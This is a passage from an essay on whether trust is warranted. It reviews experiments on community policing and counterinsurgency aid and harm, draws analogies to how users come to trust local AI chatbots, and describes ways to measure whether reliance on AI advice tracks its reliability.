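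In *The Effects of Community Policing on Trust in Police and Crime*, a short summary of the study for policymakers, Kuipers replies that the 17-month programme in the Philippines did no better than the 6-month one in Pakistan. This is weak evidence because the two places differ in many other ways, including initial trust in the police (86% in the Philippines and 23% in Pakistan), and because 17 months is still short by Chicago's standards.

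The objection is a good defence of the theory, since a circle that never reached the stage of response could hardly have produced trust. It defends the policy less well, because a police chief who adopts community policing will also have rotating officers and a limited budget, and the experiments measured its effects under those conditions. Blair and colleagues conclude that structural reforms may have to come first.

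### A friendly visit in New Haven

A much smaller intervention in the United States raised trust within days. For *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019) worked with the police in New Haven, Connecticut. They recruited 2,013 registered voters for what looked like a general opinion survey about the city, then randomly chose half of the households for an unannounced visit from a uniformed officer.

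Officers began each visit by saying that nobody was in trouble. They then talked with the resident for about ten minutes, asked for views on policing and the neighbourhood, and left a business card with a handwritten work mobile number. The officers had learned to expect suspicion and to disarm it within 20 seconds. They spoke to 412 of the 1,007 people assigned to a visit.

Three days later, the visits had raised attitudes towards the police by about 7 points on a 0-to-100 scale among the people the officers reached. The effect was still present after 21 days. It was about 11 points among Black residents and 6 among white residents, and strongest among people who had thought worst of the police. The survey covered many other topics and did not mention the visits, so people had less reason to give answers that would please the police.

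These are effects on people who met an officer. The 7-point effect falls to about 3 points when averaged over everyone assigned to a visit, including the 59% whom officers didn't reach. The average is more useful to a police chief because officers can't make people answer the door.

The same arithmetic may explain part of the contrast with the six-country study, which surveyed randomly chosen residents, whether or not they had been to a meeting. In the five countries with attendance figures, an average of 19% had been to one. If attending improved a person's opinion of the police by a quarter of a standard deviation, and nobody else's opinion changed, the average would rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is what Blair and colleagues found. So a friendly encounter may well have helped in Monrovia too. Under the theory, benefits should also have spread to neighbours, but there is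 no evidence that they did.

After a visit, New Haven residents liked the police more and also rated them as better at their job, agreeing more with statements such as "I have confidence that the police in New Haven can do their job well". Peyton and colleagues measured no change in how well the police did their job. Ten minutes of conversation gave residents almost no information about whether officers solved burglaries, and a department that solved none could have sent equally friendly officers. This gain looks suspicious under the test for manipulated trust, but the experiment can't settle the matter because it involved one department at one level of competence. A full test would repeat the visits in a city with a less competent department.

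Residents did learn some true things from the visit. An officer had asked for their views, and they now had a number to call. If someone answered when they called, the service had improved. Some residents may also have underrated the police beforehand, in which case a friendlier opinion would have been more accurate, though only by luck.

Before the visits, 95% of respondents supported the department's use of body-worn cameras. Three days after the visits, support was slightly lower in the treated group, though the difference had faded by day 21. A brief dip on one survey question is weak evidence, but it is concerning because cameras record what officers do and are one way residents can find out whether their trust is deserved. Peyton and colleagues call better relations necessary but not sufficient for more just and effective policing, and they warn against pursuing such visits in place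 of other reforms.

### Fair treatment at the roadside

Another group of experiments changed how officers behaved during ordinary police work. They draw on the theory of *procedural justice*, which the psychologist Tom Tyler developed. It holds that people dealing with an authority care a great deal about whether the process is fair, often more than about the result. In this theory, fair treatment has four parts: people get a chance to speak, the officer is neutral, the officer treats them with respect, and the officer's motives seem trustworthy. A fair encounter should first improve a person's view of that officer and then of the police in general, and finally make the person more willing to cooperate and obey the law.

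Trust gained from a respectful traffic stop is closer to warranted trust than trust gained from a social call, because treating people fairly is part of a police officer's job. A driver who trusts the police more after such a stop has seen an officer do that part well. But she has seen only one stop, and the officer may have been reading from a card.

In Queensland, Australia, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or to a script (*Procedural Justice, Routine Encounters and Citizen Perceptions of Police*, 2012). *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, reports that a normal stop took about 20 seconds and consisted of little more than instructions on how to blow into the device. Officers with the script explained how many people die in traffic accidents and why the police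 wanted to reduce the number. They also asked drivers for their opinions on police priorities.

Drivers who heard the script were 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied than those who did not. At that difference, a random driver from the scripted group would be more satisfied than a random driver from the other group about 55% of the time. Drivers who heard the script were also 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drink-driving had changed. Their reported compliance with the police was higher by a tiny 0.07 standard deviations. Only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and fewer did so in the scripted group, so irritated drivers may be missing from the results. A later analysis found that the results would survive a moderate bias of this kind.

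*Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), a review of 30 studies, supported the approach. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes a later replication in Scotland that went wrong. It involved all 20 of the country's road policing units during a Christmas road-safety campaign. Officers disliked the idea of a script, so they helped to write a list of key messages instead. Half the units delivered the messages and gave each driver a leaflet that thanked them for their time and explained the campaign.

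Drivers' ratings of how fairly officers had treated them, and of their overall satisfaction, fell relative to the comparison group. Ratings rose in the comparison group during the campaign but not in the units using the messages, where they did not clearly fall either. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Only 6.6% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and two units, both in the comparison group, supplied 39% of the responses. The messages had no detectable effect on trust in the police in general. However, all seven estimates were negative, so it would be hard to argue that the messages helped.

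MacQueen and Bradford offer several possible reasons. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to put drivers at ease, and at least 80% of drivers gave favourable answers to each question about the stop, which left little room for improvement. The additions may have made stops too long. Officers who had previously just talked to people may also have sounded like bureaucrats as they tried to remember a list of messages. The data can't show which explanation is right. In their presentation *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, MacQueen and Bradford also mention problems of police culture and say that it is difficult to separate an intervention from the organisation delivering it. Their follow-up study, *Where did it all go wrong* (2017), has "implementation failure – and more" in its subtitle.

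### When conduct improves and trust does not

Training can involve more than a list of messages. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) studied 120 crime hot spots, single street segments with a lot of crime, in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned the 28 officers who would patrol these streets to either five days of training in procedural justice or a half-day briefing on tactics. The five-day course included role-play and the history of distrust between police and residents.

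Unlike Peyton and colleagues, the researchers measured what officers did. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions. The trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on fairness and were much less often disrespectful. They also made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other hot spots during the experiment, but the effect was no longer significant in the six months afterwards. Emergency calls from the public showed no clear change.

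The police had improved by several measures, but residents of these streets did not rate them as significantly fairer, and did not see them as more legitimate, either on their own street or in the city as a whole. Weisburd and colleagues say that this result does not support the theory behind procedural-justice policing. One reason may be that the trained officers provided only about half of the policing on their streets. Officers without the training still answered emergency calls, and residents could hardly be expected to judge the two groups separately.

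Residents were less likely than people in the comparison hot spots to say that police harassed people on their street (by 0.47 standard deviations) or used too much force (by 0.34). The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they counted only changes in the hoped-for direction. With the more usual two-sided test, the result on harassment would still be significant at the 5% level, but the result on force would narrowly miss it. More than half of the gap on harassment came from opinions getting worse in the comparison hot spots.

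Together with the New Haven findings, these results show that trust and conduct can change independently. In the hot spots, residents' opinions followed conduct only on concrete questions about what happened on their own street. Answers to general questions about fairness and legitimacy may reflect old experiences, news reports and the behaviour of other officers. None of these trials tested *discrimination*, meaning whether residents trusted the better officers more than the worse ones.

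*Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of procedural-justice training with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, which found positive effects on every measure of the procedural-justice model. The trial examined officers' perceptions of policing and their behaviour in the field, so it adds to the evidence that training can change officers, but it still doesn't show that residents trust them more as a result.

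*A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) combined 123 studies with about 201,000 participants and found that people who see the police as fair also tend to see them as legitimate. The link was stronger in more developed countries. But this correlation could arise because people who already respect the police judge the same treatment more kindly. The experiments are better evidence of cause. Their effects on general trust have been small or absent, except in New Haven in the weeks after a police visit.

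### What carries over to an AI system

Applying any of this to AI requires inference. The most useful lesson concerns complaints. A health worker who notices a wrong dosage in a chatbot's answer faces the same inequality as a resident who knows about a burglary. A button for reporting errors lowers C, the burden of telling the operator, but it doesn't affect p, the chance that the operator will act. If the health worker reports three errors and sees the same wrong answers a month later, she will probably stop reporting, and the operator will lose its best source of information about what goes wrong in the field.

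The police experiments never isolated the effect of follow-through, but there is also a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on them. When an operator corrects an error and tells the person who reported it, the system becomes more reliable and that person has evidence of the improvement. An operator without the skill or staff to correct errors would find this hard to imitate, at least for users who check the answer again. A cheerful greeting is easy to imitate and doesn't make the system more reliable. Trust that comes from corrected errors is therefore more likely to be warranted, although an operator could still fix only the errors people notice.

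Following through on complaints takes authority as well as effort. The police in Pakistan could not legally pursue many of the problems that residents chose. The operator of the Rajasthan chatbot had a similar problem with inconsistent dosages in government-approved documents, because correcting the bot's source meant getting the government to correct the documents. An operator that invites complaints needs to know beforehand which ones it can resolve and who will deal with the others. The Rajasthan bot relied on nurse-midwives to answer the questions it left unanswered. If they had no time to reply, a user whom the bot had told "I don't know" would be left without an answer.

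Continuity also matters for a chatbot. It can keep records of every conversation and isn't transferred as police officers are, but the people who run it do leave. If the one employee who understands the village's complaints leaves when a pilot ends, residents are in much the same position as those in Punjab with a new officer every month. Replacing the underlying model can have a similar effect, because the new model may repeat errors that users had reported and the operator had fixed.

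Complaint numbers are easy to misread in both settings. Police records in Uganda showed more crime in the areas with community policing, but Blair and colleagues suspect that only the reporting of crime had increased. An operator that starts answering complaints may likewise receive more of them, and a manager who treats the increase as a failure could end the practice that caused it.

Police can stop, search and arrest people, which limits the comparison with AI systems. Much of what residents want from police is restraint, which is why the hot-spot trial asked about harassment and force. Procedural justice is a theory about people who are subject to someone else's power, so it may apply to an AI system that helps decide who receives a benefit or a home. A chatbot that answers questions about vaccines has no such power, and a user who dislikes it can often ignore it, which nobody can do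 with the police. The soldiers in studies of counterinsurgency, who hand out aid and compensation where they fight, are even less like a chatbot in this respect.

The New Haven result is even less likely to transfer to an AI system. Peyton and colleagues based the visits on research on contact between groups, which found that meeting a member of a distrusted group as an equal can reduce hostility towards the whole group. A resident on her doorstep could see the officer's face and judge whether he was listening. The visit also took ten minutes of an officer's time during a staff shortage, so it was at least weak evidence that the department cared what she thought. A developer can write a polite greeting once and have a chatbot repeat it to a million people at almost no cost, whether or not anyone at the company reads their replies.

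## Evidence from counterinsurgency campaigns

Armies fighting insurgents also try to win over local people, with much larger budgets than police forces have. The United States spent at least $29 billion on reconstruction in Iraq between March 2003 and December 2007, partly on the theory that better services would help restore order. Researchers have since tested whether such help changes what civilians think of a government, and studied what happens when soldiers harm civilians.

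### Why armies need civilians to talk

An army with helicopters and artillery can usually defeat any insurgents it can find. Its main problem is finding them, because they hide among civilians, but their neighbours often know where they are. At a council meeting in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar in 2006, a Shia sheikh told his Sunni colleagues that the fighters "don't pop up from the ground. Some of you know who they are."

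Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, turned this idea into a model with three players. The government chooses how much to spend on local services and how much military effort to make. At the same time, the rebels choose how much violence to attempt. Civilians see these choices, then decide whether to tell the government what they know about the rebels.

Let g be the value of the services, v the harm that rebel violence does to civilians, and n the civilians' dislike of living under the government. If the government controls the area, their welfare depends on c + g − n, where c is their ordinary consumption. If the rebels control it, the government withdraws its services and the attacks continue, so their welfare depends on c − v. Civilians want the government to win, and share what they know, when the first quantity is larger than the second, which simplifies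 to

g + v > n.

Neither the government nor the rebels know n exactly. Suppose they know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If g is 2 and v is 3, there is a 50% chance that civilians will inform. The army must also act on the information, so the chance that the government ends up in control is 50% multiplied by a factor that rises with military effort. If that factor is 0.6, the government has a 30% chance of control, and two more units of services raise it to 42%. If the factor is 0.3, the same services raise the chance only from 15% to 21%. Services and military effort therefore make each other more effective.

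Rebel violence also hurts civilians, and too much of it will persuade them to inform on the rebels. Better services reduce how much violence civilians will tolerate before informing, so the rebels should respond by attacking less. Berman and colleagues tested this prediction in Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008, using data on $2.9 billion of spending on mostly small projects, much of it at the discretion of local military commanders. Spending tended to be highest where violence was highest, as the model predicts if a government spends more where rebels can attack most easily. Once the researchers accounted for such differences between districts, more spending was associated with less violence, particularly for smaller projects and from 2007 onwards, when the United States had sent more troops.

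Trust plays no part in this model. Civilians inform because they would be better off if the government won, whether or not they think it means well. The Iraqi data can't show whether trust mattered too, because they record attacks and spending but not what civilians thought or told the army.

### Asking what people are afraid to say

It is difficult to learn what civilians think during a war, because an interviewer might report to either side and the safest answer is whatever the more powerful side wants to hear. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) used two indirect methods to survey young people in Kandahar, a city in southern Afghanistan where the Taliban had many supporters.

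The first method is the *endorsement experiment*. Interviewers describe a policy and ask how strongly the respondent supports it. They tell some respondents, chosen at random, that the Afghan government endorses the policy, and tell others that the Taliban do. Both groups judge the same policy, so a difference in their average support shows how people feel about the endorsers. Nobody has to give an opinion of the Taliban, and no single answer reveals one. But the method depends on people caring who endorses a policy, and a respondent with firm views on the policy may give the same answer either way.

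The second method, *randomised response*, asks direct questions, such as whether the respondent would give money to the Taliban. First the respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. There is a one-in-six chance that it tells him to say "yes", a one-in-six chance that it tells him to say "no", and a two-in-three chance that it tells him to answer truthfully. If π is the share of people whose true answer is yes, the share who say yes will be

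P = 1/6 + (2/3)π,

so researchers can recover π as 1.5 × (P − 1/6). If 30% say yes, the true figure is about 20%, and nobody can tell which individuals meant it.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. In the example, researchers would need about three times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The protection is also incomplete, because a yes still raises the chance that the respondent's true answer is yes, from 20% to 56% in the example.

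People who depend on the operator of an AI system may also give polite answers instead of candid ones. In Rajasthan, the organisation that ran the chatbot had supplied the health workers' phones, so the workers might have been reluctant to tell its staff that they distrusted the bot. In an endorsement experiment, researchers could show workers the same piece of advice and attribute it at random to the bot or to a nurse-midwife. They could also use randomised response to ask whether workers pass on answers without checking them, but with only 20 workers, the randomisation would add so much noise that the result would mean little.

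### Training and cash in Kandahar

Lyall and colleagues used these methods to evaluate a programme run by Mercy Corps, an aid organisation. The programme recruited 2,597 people, whose average age was 20. More than three quarters had earned no net income in the previous month. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive vocational training, a single payment of $75 by mobile phone, both, or neither. The training lasted three or six months, in subjects from motorcycle repair to tailoring. The researchers estimated that $75 was about four months' wages for an unskilled male labourer in the city.

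Clerical errors prevented the team from matching most participants to a mobile-money account. Only 1,168 could enter the lottery for cash, and 586 won. The team surveyed participants two weeks after the payment and again about eight months later.

Training slightly improved people's finances. By the second survey, those assigned to it were 5.3 percentage points more likely to have earned some cash in the previous month, but their support for either side had not changed. The cash transfers had almost no lasting economic effect, because most recipients withdrew the money at once and spent it on needs such as rent and food.

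But the cash did change people's politics temporarily. Two weeks after the payment, the endorsement questions showed a shift of 12.8 points away from the Taliban and towards the government (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 24.3). Those results alone would have supported making the payments, but eight months later the gain had disappeared. Recipients who had not also received training were now 10.8 points more willing to act for the Taliban relative to the government than similar people who had received no cash. They were also 14.6 points more likely to say that violence against an unfair state could be justified.

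Lyall and colleagues report that cash and training together did better, raising support for the government for at least eight months without raising incomes. Their main evidence is that the effect of cash on willingness to act for one side or the other was 16.7 points higher among people with training than among people without (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 29.8). Nearly two thirds of that difference comes from the backlash among untrained recipients. The remaining 6 points or so are the effect of adding cash to training, and a shift of that size could easily be due to chance. The endorsement questions also showed no significant difference.

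The result is therefore better evidence that training prevented a backlash than that the combination won people over. Men who received both did become more willing to join the Afghan security forces, which is some evidence for the stronger claim, but this is one of many subgroup results. Also, about a third of participants missed the final survey.

### Aid as a signal

Lyall and colleagues suggest that aid could change people's politics without making them better off because it gave them information about their government. Many people in Kandahar rarely saw an official and had little reason to think that the state cared about them or could help them. A programme that arrived as promised was evidence of commitment and competence. On this account, training and cash together were more convincing than either alone because getting two different kinds of help made it easier to see a pattern.

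Officials worked hard to send this signal. They attended the opening sessions, made visible "spot checks" on the training centres, gave speeches at graduation and handed out government-branded certificates. The centres were in government buildings, and officials had helped to design the programme. But Mercy Corps paid the rent and salaries, and participants were told by text message that the cash came from a "foreign donor".

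Lyall and colleagues call this explanation speculative, because they had not set out the argument about credit before the experiment. They suggest testing it by randomly varying whether the government, a charity or a foreign donor gets the credit for a payment.

If they are right, much of the extra support looks like manipulated trust, because a less competent government could have sent officials to the same ceremonies and handed out the same certificates. The signal carried some information, since attracting a good programme and helping to run it takes some competence, but participants had no easy way to tell how much of the work the government had done.

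Local AI systems can create the same confusion. If the Rajasthan chatbot gives good advice, users may credit the health ministry named in its first messages instead of the charity that runs it. They may then trust the next system that carries the ministry's name, whoever runs it.

The government played a larger part in the National Solidarity Programme, Afghanistan's largest development programme. Foreign donors paid for it and aid organisations helped to deliver it, but a government ministry ran it. Each village elected a council with equal numbers of men and women, which received a grant of $200 per household, up to $60,000, for projects such as wells, roads or literacy courses. *Winning Hearts and Minds?*, by Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, reports a trial that compared 250 villages randomly chosen to receive the programme in 2007 with 250 similar villages that had to wait until at least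 2011.

Villagers in the programme viewed their economic situation and both local and central government more favourably, but military records showed no clear change in the number of security incidents nearby. Beath and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that better opinions might take time to affect the fighting, or that insurgents might have attacked villages that accepted government aid. Villagers might also have passed on more information, which reduced violence over an area too wide for a comparison of villages to detect.

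The researchers had to choose districts with acceptable security, and none were in the south, where Kandahar is, so their results apply to the more secure parts of the country. People there could see a well being dug and use it afterwards, which was better evidence about the government than a speech at a graduation.

### What harm does to cooperation

During the Iraq war, anyone could call a telephone hotline to report insurgent activity. The Coalition, the American-led forces fighting alongside the Iraqi government, set it up in January 2005 and modeled it on a British hotline in Northern Ireland. Calling was dangerous because insurgents at roadblocks checked phones for outgoing calls, and would almost certainly torture and kill anyone they caught informing. They also tried to jam the line, which received more than 5,000 calls a day, three quarters of them harassment or death threats.

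Informing required something close to trust, because a caller depended on the operators to protect her identity and on the army to act on her information without killing her neighbours.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) uses declassified weekly counts of the tips that Coalition and Iraqi staff had judged useful, from this hotline and many local channels. The counts cover 13 provinces from June 2007 to July 2008, with a median of 24 useful tips per province each week. Shaver and Shapiro compared changes in tips with changes in the number of civilians killed during fighting the week before. They argue that, from one week to the next, whether a bullet or bomb hits a bystander is largely chance, so these deaths should work somewhat like a random experiment.

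Each civilian killed by insurgents led to about 0.2 more useful tips the following week. When the analysis gave more weight to populous provinces, the increase was 0.24, and each civilian killed by the Coalition led to about 0.64 fewer tips. That drop was statistically significant only in the weighted analysis. In a 2016 working paper of the same title, Shaver and Shapiro had reported larger effects, with 0.8 fewer tips for each death caused by the Coalition and 0.5 more for each death caused by insurgents. But the difference in size between those two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

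The researchers found that tips rose after insurgent killings, which is evidence against the idea that people simply stay indoors after a killing and see less to report. We would also expect a stronger reaction against the Coalition, because angry civilians can punish it by withholding tips, whereas they have to risk their lives to punish the insurgents by informing.

The tip data are strong evidence that harm affects civilians' cooperation, but weaker evidence that civilians can tell a careful army from a careless one. The study's method depends on deaths that happened by chance. If soldiers were just as careful in a week when a shell hit a house as in a week when it hit an empty field, then civilians were responding to bad luck rather than the army's conduct. People can learn something about an army's care from a death, as users can learn something about a bot from one wrong answer, but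 they can learn very little from a single week's deaths.

*Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey answers from 86,524 people in Afghanistan. Those who thought the government did too little to avoid harming civilians were about 9 percentage points less likely to say they would very probably report a roadside bomb. Those who thought the same of the insurgents were 11 points more likely to say they would. People who already disliked the government may have judged its efforts more harshly, so these results show only a correlation.

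Wright and colleagues also studied people's behavior using nearly 100,000 intelligence reports. A one-standard-deviation increase in insurgent attacks that harmed civilians raised the number of tips the next week by 12%. More tips led to more arrests of insurgents and more discoveries of bombs and weapons. The military did not release data on harm caused by government and foreign forces, so the researchers couldn't compare the two sides.

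Tips did not clearly rise after mortar and rocket attacks, in which witnesses have trouble telling who fired. Wright and colleagues suggest that people need to know whom to blame before they will punish anyone. An AI system's wrong answer could come from the model, the documents it searched or the organisation that chose them, and a user who can't tell which may not know where to complain.

### Harsher judgement of outsiders

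People judge harm differently depending on who causes it. In a 2013 study, Lyall, Graeme Blair and Imai used endorsement experiments to survey people in five Afghan provinces where the Taliban had strong support. According to Hanson's summary of the study in *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan*, people harmed by the international forces were far more likely to support the Taliban than people who had not been harmed. Those harmed by the Taliban moved only slightly towards the international forces. Aid from either side did not change support for that side.

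The study did not assign harm at random, and Hanson describes how cause and effect might be reversed. People may blame whichever side they already oppose when they aren't sure who fired, or the two sides may use violence against different kinds of people. The study provides evidence against these explanations but can't completely rule them out. Shaver and Shapiro cite a related experiment in which changing the ethnicity of the people in a fictional incident changed how much Afghans approved of informing.

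Prior loyalty also mattered in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, found that insurgent attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. But the drop did not occur in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, and the rise did not occur in mixed areas.

A distant technology company might therefore lose more trust over a wrong dosage than a local clinic whose bot made the same mistake. Nobody in these studies was judging an AI system, however, and foreign soldiers are outsiders in a much stronger sense than a software company. If the pattern does carry over, patients may give up a good system because outsiders run it. They may also keep using a bad one because they have known the clinic's staff for years, so a local partner can make people judge a system less harshly without improving it.

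### Paying for harm

Coalition forces often paid civilians whom they had injured or bereaved. These *condolence payments* expressed sympathy without admitting fault. Silverman's *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020) matched records of 4,046 payments in Iraq between 2004 and 2008 with records of civilian harm and insurgent attacks. It found less insurgent violence where the Coalition had compensated its victims, whether it gave cash or help in kind. Silverman argues that civilians took the payments as evidence of the soldiers' intentions, and that those who had assumed soldiers didn't care whom they hurt revised that belief.

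Other studies found similar patterns. *Restitution or Retribution* found less violence where the United States made more payments to Iraqis whom the Coalition had detained, judged innocent and released. The difference was clearest for the kinds of attack that informers can best prevent. In the five Afghan provinces, harmed people whom soldiers had approached with an apology and compensation supported the international forces nearly as much as people who had not been harmed. But soldiers had approached only 16% of those harmed, and may have chosen people who were already more sympathetic.

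Critics object to the purpose of the payments. Gregory (2019) argues in *The costs of war* that the military used them as a weapons system to achieve its own goals, and so treated Afghans and Iraqis as a means to an end. One military handbook for commanders had the phrase "Money as a Weapons System" in its title, which supports his argument. Coalition forces spent more than $50 million on condolence payments in Afghanistan and Iraq, and critics called the payments low and inconsistent. Gilbert accepts in *The Gift of War* that the money can relieve immediate need, but points out that no legal norms governed who should receive it.

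A bereaved family is better off with the money whatever the motive behind it, but the motive matters to what the family should believe afterwards. If soldiers pay in order to reduce attacks, and the payments work because civilians conclude that the soldiers care about them, then the civilians have partly misunderstood the soldiers' motive.

Families compensated for a death may still be right to expect the army to be more careful. An army that loses information every time it kills a bystander has a reason to avoid killing bystanders, which resembles what Russell Hardin called encapsulated interest. But that reason disappears when the army no longer needs the information, and compensation for one death doesn't prevent the next. Families have better evidence that the army will be more careful if it also changes the rule or tactic that led to the death. When the operator of an AI system apologises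 or pays compensation after a failure, people likewise have to judge whether it will be more careful in future.

### Cooperation under threat

Much of the behaviour that these studies count as support could come from people with no trust. Condra and Shapiro quote an account in which American troops bulldozed fruit groves in Dhuluaya, a village north of Baghdad, and told the farmers it was punishment for not informing on the resistance. If a frightened farmer had then called the hotline, his call would have looked the same in the data as one from a neighbour who trusted the government. Shaver and Shapiro acknowledge that people could also give tips out of revenge.

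Aid could also carry a threat. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who ran small projects in Afghanistan, 61% said they would halt a project if local people increased their support for anti-government groups. Berman and colleagues model a government that likewise gives no weight to civilians' welfare and provides services only to get information. They call this assumption extreme and say it may best fit an occupying power or a dictatorship.

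An official could put milder pressure on health workers by telling them to use a chatbot and monitoring whether they did. Heavy use would then be no better evidence of trust than the farmer's call.

War also forces people to choose between two sides, so the surveys measured support for the government relative to the Taliban. That relative support can rise because people have come to fear the Taliban more. Villagers don't face the same choice with a chatbot, because they can dislike it without supporting a rival.

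An army also has little reason to care whether it deserves the support it wins. It wants more tips and fewer attacks, and if impressive ceremonies produced them, ceremonies would serve it as well as good government. The operator of a local AI system is in a similar position if it judges its success by how many people use the system or say they trust it, because better advertising could raise both numbers without any improvement in the system's answers.

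## How to measure whether trust tracks reliability

Operators usually know how many people use their system, and some ask users whether they trust it, but neither figure shows whether that trust is warranted. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on chatbots that advise patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. It also cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, on written descriptions of patients. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. The poll measured use and the test measured reliability, but neither recorded what people did with a wrong answer. To find out whether trust tracks reliability, researchers need to know what advice a person received, whether it was right, and what the person then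 did.

### What people say and what they do

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests and questionnaires on AI use, describes a 12-item scale of trust in automation and a three-item short version. The short version predicted whether people intended to rely on a system. Scores on both versions changed when researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, so a good questionnaire can detect a change in trust. But the score alone can't show whether people trust a system too much, because an average of six out of seven could be right for one village's bot and dangerously high for a less reliable bot in another village.

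Questionnaire scores are also only loosely related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so one explains about 18% of the variance in the other. What people say about AI can even contradict how they use it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little faith in AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some people who said they checked everything accepted AI-written summaries uncritically.

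Opinion surveys that ask about "AI" in general are even weaker evidence about one local system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI advice. A survey of current users also leaves out everyone who stopped using the system, perhaps after a bad answer. People who depend on the operator may give polite answers rather than candid ones. The indirect questions used in Afghanistan can reduce this problem, but only with large samples.

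Asking people how likely a particular answer is to be right works better, because researchers can compare their estimates with whether the answer was right. But people may think harder about an answer when asked to rate it, and they risk nothing by saying "90%".

Observed reliance avoids both problems because it records what people did when it mattered. But as with usage figures, people also accept answers for reasons other than trust, such as already knowing the answer. Checking is just as ambiguous, since a user who checks everything may be suspicious or conscientious. It is more informative to measure whether people check wrong answers more often than right ones.

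### Three users of the same system

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Each user accepts or rejects every answer, and a user who rejects one finds the right answer half the time. Let r be the system's reliability, here 0.8. Let H be the share of right answers that a user accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Her overall acceptance rate is

a = rH + (1 − r)F.

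A simple measure of calibration is a − r, which is positive if she accepts too often and zero if her acceptance rate matches the system's reliability. Discrimination is H − F.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Calibration gap | Discrimination | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 16 | +12 points | 15 points | 80 |
| B | 72 | 4 | −4 points | 70 points | 84 |
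| C | 64 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

B, for example, accepts 72 right answers, rejects 24 answers, and finds the right one in 12 of those cases, for a score of 84. Only B does better than the system alone. C does worst, even though C's acceptance rate equals the system's reliability exactly, because C can't tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts 80% of each. C would have scored 80 by accepting everything unread. A reads the answers and rejects a few, but also scores 80, so the effort gains nothing.

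If q is the chance of finding the right answer after a rejection, the user's final accuracy is

q + (1 − q)rH − q(1 − r)F,

which in this example is 0.5 + 0.4H − 0.1F. For someone with no discrimination, H and F are equal, and accuracy rises with every extra answer she accepts as long as the system is more reliable than her alternative. Telling C to be more careful in general would therefore lower C's score. C needs help in spotting which answers are wrong, or a better source to consult after rejecting one.

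The score weights all errors equally. If accepting a wrong dosage could kill a patient and rejecting a right one only leads to a phone call, it makes sense to reject many right answers to catch one wrong one.

### Published measures of reliance

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate how well people tell two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from AI. The two quantities are

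d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell right advice from wrong, and a negative c means that she tends to accept advice whatever its quality. The advantage over H − F is that, if the theory's assumptions hold, a user who simply becomes more cautious will change her c and keep the same d′.

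Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with someone's judgement, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. On those averages, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong (a d′ of about 0.4) and too reluctant to take advice (a c of about 0.6). The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. People got roughly 17 or 18 of these right and would have got 21 right by always following the AI.

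The 34% and 80% are examples of two measures that have become common since 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. About half of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) use these measures. These measures improve on counting accepted answers because they leave out cases where someone accepts a correct answer she already knew, and so hasn't relied on the AI.

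To use these measures, researchers have to ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 studies did. This is awkward in the field, because a health worker often asks a chatbot when she has no answer of her own, and making her guess first could change how she treats the reply. Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the studies used laypeople or crowd workers and that seven simulated the AI.

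Stated confidence has its own pair of measures. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by how confident people were in them and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

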